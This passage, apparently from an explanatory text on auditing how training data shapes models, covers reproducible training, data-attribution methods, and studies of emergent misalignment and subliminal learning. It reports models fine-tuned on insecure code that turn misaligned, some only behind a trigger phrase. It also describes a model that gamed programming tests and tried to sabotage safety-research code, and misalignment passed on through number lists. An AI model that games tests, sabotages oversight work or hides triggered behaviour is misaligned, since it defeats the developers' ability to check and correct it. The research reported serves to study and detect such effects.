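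In September 2026 the company Gensyn went further. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can check exactly, on several kinds of processor. The team fixed the order of every addition and every piece of text, published the data, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the model's state at each step. An auditor can rerun one step on an ordinary computer and compare fingerprints. No single auditor could repeat the whole run, so the team plans for many to check different steps. Training took 29.5 days and cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software.

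A complete audit of this kind would prove that the developer used the declared data and no other, which matters because a few undisclosed examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The auditor would be certain which texts went in, but would still have to find out what the model learned from them. Rebuilding the lender's network exactly, for example, only produces a second copy of a file the lender already had. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what an audit can show when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

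### Tracing an output to its training examples

An inspector might ask which training examples led to a particular output. A good answer would reduce the model's training-opacity, the inability of experts to say how the data produced its weights. Training-data attribution estimates how an output would have changed if the developers had left an example out. Developers could measure this directly by retraining without the example, but that takes a whole training run for every example, so attribution methods use calculus to estimate the change.

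The one-weight model from earlier shows how. It started at zero, moved halfway towards each answer it saw, and ended at 0.25 after seeing the answers 1 and 0. Give each example a strength, v1 or v2, that is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent:

```
after the answer 1:  weight = 0.5·v1
after the answer 0:  weight = 0.5·v1·(1 − 0.5·v2)
```

With both strengths at 1, the final weight rises at a rate of 0.25 as v1 increases and falls at the same rate as v2 increases. These rates are the two examples' influences. They predict a final weight of 0 without the first example and 0.5 without the second, and both predictions are exactly right. To predict the effect of removing both examples, the method adds the two changes, which cancel out and leave the weight at 0.25. But without any examples, the weight would have stayed at 0, so the estimates can fail when too much data is removed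 at once.

An example's influence also depends on the order of training. If the example with the answer 0 comes first, the model is already at zero and doesn't move, so that example has no influence, even though the dataset is the same.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate such influences exactly for real networks by working backwards through every step of training, with the seed and the order of the data fixed. To test the method, they removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the network, and compared its errors with those the method had predicted. Over many removals, the correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, where the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. For the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed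 more data, up to 20%, as one would expect from the one-weight model. An inspector may well want to predict the effect of removing a whole source of data, which could easily make up that large a share.

Fixing the seed also narrows the question to what this run would have produced. Most methods estimate how new models would behave on average, and Ilyas and Engstrom describe the remaining variation between seeds as "fundamentally unattributable to data". If a network trained with a different seed would have approved an applicant, a list of past borrowers cannot fully explain why this network refused her.

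To explain one output, the exact method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A lender with 1,000 refusals to explain would need the computation of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this by using one backward pass to measure a weighted sum of several outputs. They choose a small number of informative sums and estimate the separate influences from those. Their estimates were better than those of existing methods using the same amount of computation, but the largest language model they tested had 92 million weights.

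Approximations that need less computation can handle many outputs at once, but they have trouble with facts that appear often in the training data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as what a made-up computer function returns, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary search for matching words did well throughout.

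Part of the fault was in the calculation. The methods measure how strongly a document would still correct the model, and a model that has already learned a fact needs almost no correction. Yu and colleagues removed this effect and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. But better formulas can't remove a more basic difficulty. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one changes almost nothing, so an accurate method should assign each very little influence.

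For large language models, these estimates are still weak evidence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only loosely matched what happened when researchers removed data or changed its weight in training.

### Insecure code and broader misconduct

Someone who reads the training data instead of calculating its influence can badly misjudge what a model will learn from it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers wanted. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

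Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. An inspector who looked only at the answers couldn't have told which of the two insecure-code datasets was harmful. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. It was also misaligned only when that phrase appeared, so ordinary tests would have missed the misalignment.

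Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect later that year in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found the effect in three families of open models, including one model with only half a billion weights. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. They also mention a survey, taken before the first result was published, in which experts found that result highly unexpected. The training data in this case was short and easy to read, so the survey is good evidence that complete records would not have been enough to predict the effect at the time.

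Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after the fine-tuning. They found a feature for a "toxic persona", which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. Strengthening this feature made an aligned model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. The original fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a character the model had already learned to imitate, so neither the insecure code nor the earlier text explains the result alone.

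The effect can occur without deliberately bad data. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on the company's programming exercises by tricking the tests. It also became misaligned in other ways, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. One sentence in a prompt can therefore matter more than thousands of examples, and someone reading the records would need to know this to notice the sentence.

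Now that these results are public, inspectors can look for insecure code or tolerated cheating and ask for extra tests. They will be able to make better predictions from records as researchers learn more about what training does, but so far each such discovery has come from experiments on trained models.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A careful reader could have seen that something was wrong with the data in the insecure-code experiment, but not in the experiment described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't just a list of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite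 animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction about owls had no such effect.

The same thing happened with misalignment, a more serious trait. The teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data it generated. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Other language models could not reliably detect the trait when asked to inspect the data.

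The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights, or nearly the same. Numbers from one company's model generally didn't pass its preference to a different model. A network with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose it answers a question about numbers with 2a + b and a question about owls with 3a:

```
                         a      b      numbers   owls
student before           1      1      3         3
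teacher                  1.2    1      3.4       3.6
student after one step   1.08   1.04   3.2       3.24
```

Someone has raised the teacher's a to increase the teacher's score for owls, and this also changes its answer about numbers. Training the student to copy the number 3.4 raises both of the student's weights and its score for owls. A student that started with an a of 1.6 and a b of 0.4 would answer 3.6 about numbers, so the same training example would lower both weights and reduce its score for owls from 4.8 to 4.68.

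Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a student and a teacher share their starting weights and differ by one small step of training, a small step towards any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. The proof doesn't cover real fine-tuning, which takes many steps and uses sampled text. Simon Schrodi and colleagues examined that case in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) and traced most of the effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the training mostly prevented the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too. The effect is fragile, at least in the forms they tested.

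Good records help here. The lists of numbers look harmless, but if records showed which model generated them, and which model that one came from, an inspector would know that the student could have inherited something. The inspector would still have to test the student to find out what.

### The limits of screening data

Developers screen training data for harmful content, but no person can read it all. Sarkar (2022) estimated in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Even the much smaller ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million images, included photographs of real people under insulting labels for years before researchers looked into them. Software can scan all the data, but it flags only what someone has programmed or trained it to detect.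 In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model.

A clean result from a data screen is a reason to think the data doesn't contain the kinds of content the screen looks for. People still have to check the finished model itself, because the screen's result isn't evidence that the model will behave well.

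### What the records can establish

Records are most useful for assigning responsibility, as Kroll argued, and underspecification doesn't weaken this. Somebody still decides to use a network, even though nobody picks its seed for the effect on applicants. If the lender knew that networks trained from other seeds would decide many cases differently, and used this one without comparing them, a regulator can ask why.

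With enough money and sufficiently detailed records, it is also possible to establish that a model came from the process its developer describes. Most buyers don't need a retrained model to match every weight. A hospital might only want to know whether a second team following the same records would get a model that passes the same tests. Several training runs with different seeds would answer that better than one exact copy, because they would show how much the results vary.

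Records can also reveal the causes of some errors, such as the cost target in the hospital software and the half-translated examples behind Claude's replies in Russian. In both cases, people first noticed a pattern in the model's behavior and then looked for its source in the records.

To confirm a suspected cause, a team can change one thing, retrain and compare the results, as Betley's team did with secure code. The comparison has to allow for chance. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as on the pixelated photographs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points even when the change has no effect. With ten runs of each version, that falls to about 1.1 points, so a real effect of three points would probably be distinguishable from chance. Repeated training is practical for a lender's network, which may train in minutes.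 For the largest language models, developers have to run the comparison on smaller models and hope the result carries over.
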